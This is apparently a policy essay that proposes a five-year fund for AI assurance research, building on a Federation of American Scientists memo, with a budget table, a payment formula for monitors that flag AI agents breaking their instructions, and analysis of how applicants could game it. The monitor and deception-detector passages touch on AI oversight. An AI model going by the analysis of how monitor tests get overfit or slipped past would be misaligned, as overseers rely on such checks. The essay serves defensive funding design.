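*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists in the United States, proposes ways to fund AI assurance, meaning research that gives people good reason to trust an AI system. It recommends choosing the form of payment by how mature the technology is. Fast, small grants would support basic research, and purchase commitments would support things with clear milestones, such as secure computer clusters for training large models. A fellowship for young researchers, including the grants some of them would award, would cost about $40 million a year.

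Kraprayoon proposes a yearly survey of progress across the field, which would help the government choose priorities but wouldn't show whether a particular grant had worked. According to the memo, an earlier programme of fast grants linked more than 10% of its projects to transformative results. A funder that copied it should expect most of its grants not to produce such results.

### Matching the payment to the work

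The form of payment should depend on whether the funder can specify the result, which is a separate question from how close the result is. Economists first proposed purchase commitments for vaccines that did not exist, such as one against malaria, because a trial could show whether a future vaccine worked. Nobody can write a comparable test for "an AI system that shares human values", and that would still be true if a solution were six months away.

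A funder can specify and test many tools, evaluations and security fixes. It should pay for these mostly on tested results, so that the developer, who knows more than the funder about the chances of success, bears most of the risk of failure. For open research, the funder should pay researchers and their costs after experts have judged the proposal. It should not add a bonus for papers, because China's patent payments showed that applicants readily produce whatever the state counts.

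Some work needs a grant first and a prize or purchase commitment later. A team with an idea for a better way to detect deception in models can't promise a working detector, so it needs a grant. If the idea works, the funder can specify what a detector must do and pay whoever builds one that does it.

### A fund of £50 million a year

The scheme below would run for five years and cost £250 million. Universities, charities, independent researchers and small companies could apply. Large AI developers could not receive cash, since a grant is unlikely to change what they do, but they could offer their models for testing.

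| Part | £ million a year | Share | Trigger | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter grants: 100 of £80,000 | 8 | 16% | Expert panel, then a lottery among borderline proposals | Records of the work |
| Follow-on grants: 32 of £500,000 | 16 | 32% | Experts read the starter work | Auditors inspect records before the award |
| Specified tools and fixes | 14 | 28% | Hidden tests, then paid use | The fund assigns the tester |
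| Replications: 30 of £100,000 | 3 | 6% | A second team finishes an agreed repeat, whatever it finds | Published plan and data |
| Delayed awards | 3 | 6% | Outside users show that work from three years ago proved useful | Judges contact the users |
| Audits and testing | 4 | 8% | The fund picks what to check | A second group repeats a sample |
| Administration | 2 | 4% | Running costs | Published accounts |

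Starter grants would last nine months, and the fund would pay them in advance because an independent researcher may have no savings. The panel would sort proposals into "fund", "reject" and "can't tell", and a lottery would choose among the last group. Howell's finding about ranks suggests that little would be lost by choosing at random. The lottery would also allow a fair comparison, since the fund could see how much of the work the losers did without a grant.

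Experts would decide on follow-on grants by reading the work itself, and would count an honest negative result as progress. A team could change its plan or bring in investors without losing its place, unlike the American firms that had to stick to their strategy. Any team could take some of its grant as computing time. The same panel would review donated computing credits, and each credit would be assigned to a named project so that auditors could compare the computer logs with the plan.

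Each year the fund would also publish four specifications for tools or fixes, with £3.5 million for each. One might ask for a monitor that notices when an AI agent breaks its instructions. The assigned tester would run it on 1,000 secret recordings, half of which contain a violation. If $c$ is the share of violations the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of innocent recordings it wrongly flags, the fund would pay

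$$£1\text{ million} \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{c - 0.8}{0.2} - 10f\right).$$

The 0.8 is the share of violations that existing tools are assumed to catch, so the fund pays only for improvement. A monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent recordings would earn £650,000. One that flags everything would earn nothing. The payment rises smoothly with the result, so one extra percentage point never changes it by a large amount. If several monitors earn money, the fund would divide each payment by the number of monitors that earn it.

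The other £2.5 million would cover three quarters of the price when hospitals, insurers, councils and other outside users buy the tool, and the buyers would pay the rest. Like private buyers of Chinese electric cars, they would have a reason to complain about a useless product because they had spent their own money on it. The developer would have to pass a new secret test every year to keep this subsidy, which would pay for upkeep.

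The fund would stop taking applications after year five. It would set aside money for delayed awards and pay them three years later, so the last award would come in year eight and someone who started a project in year five could still win one. Money for tools that nobody built would return to the Treasury.

### How an applicant would attack it

A research group could split one project into five applications under five names. This gains little, because grants cover costs and the fund would check that nobody had charged more than a full working week across all of them. A tool developer has more to gain. Suppose two rival monitors would each earn £650,000 alone, but together they share that sum and get £325,000 each. A developer that enters a second copy of its monitor under another company's name turns two entrants into three and raises its own total to £433,000. The tester can often spot this,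 because copies miss the same recordings. The developer could make its copy behave differently, but the changes would probably lower the copy's score, so the attack mostly fails.

**False claims.** A team that invents its starter results could win £500,000, so auditors would inspect every finalist's records before the larger award. If this cost £5,000 for each of 50 finalists, the total would be £250,000. Full outside checks on a fifth of the follow-on projects, at roughly £100,000 per check, would add about £640,000. The fund could afford both, and under the deterrence rule crude fraud would then be unlikely to pay off. But these checks would not stop weak tests that were honestly recorded.

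The subsidy for use is also open to collusion. A developer could charge a friendly buyer £100,000, collect £75,000 from the fund and hand back the buyer's £25,000. Buyers' complaints are meant to protect the fund, but this buyer would have no reason to complain. Usage logs and a price cap limit the damage, and a ban for both parties would discourage buyers, but some of these deals would probably still happen.

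Developers will design for whatever the specification describes. Keeping the recordings secret stops them from memorising the answers, but they can still gain by taking the test repeatedly. A monitor that really catches 90% of violations will score a little higher or lower on each set of 500. The best of twenty attempts would be about 2.5 percentage points too high, which is worth an extra £125,000. With two attempts a year, the gain falls to about £38,000. The larger problem is that a monitor can do well on this year's kinds of violation and miss next year's. The yearly retest detects this only after a delay, and only if the people who write the recordings keep up with what AI agents are doing.

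The objection that recipients will relabel existing work holds up best. Chinese manufacturers had to rename office costs to qualify for research money, but a professor who already has a grant to study how models work inside needs only to describe the next year of it as safety research, and that description may be accurate. Something similar happened with American states' tax credits for "angel" investors, who put their own money into young companies. The credits raised the number of such investments by about 18%, but they don't appear to have created more high-tech firms or jobs. Investors had often applied the label to informal stakes held by the founder's relatives or by insiders.

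The panel could ask applicants what other funding they have, but this would probably catch only the careless ones. If 30% of the follow-on money still went to work that would have happened anyway, the fund would lose £4.8 million a year. The lottery would let the fund measure this loss among starter grants and then move money towards the kinds of applicant whose grants lead to the most extra work.

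The lottery makes lobbying panel members less useful, because their support for a borderline proposal only gets it into the draw. The fund could also bar panel members who have recently worked with an applicant. In a small field that would exclude many of the best judges, so the fund would need to recruit some from neighbouring subjects such as computer security.

Lobbying over specifications is harder to stop, because each one is worth £3.5 million and a developer gains most if its own approach becomes the standard. Kremer and colleagues warn of the same problem with vaccines. They also point out that officials who have chosen a target care more about getting a product out than about saving the money set aside for it. They suggest having several groups design commitments for different targets and compete for the funding. The fund could do this and publish every draft, along with the names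 of those who asked for changes.

Even so, a company with a nearly finished product has far more reason to lobby than somebody with an early idea, so the four specifications will tend to cover problems that are nearly solved. That is one reason to keep almost half the budget in grants for open research, where nobody has to persuade an official to write a specification first.
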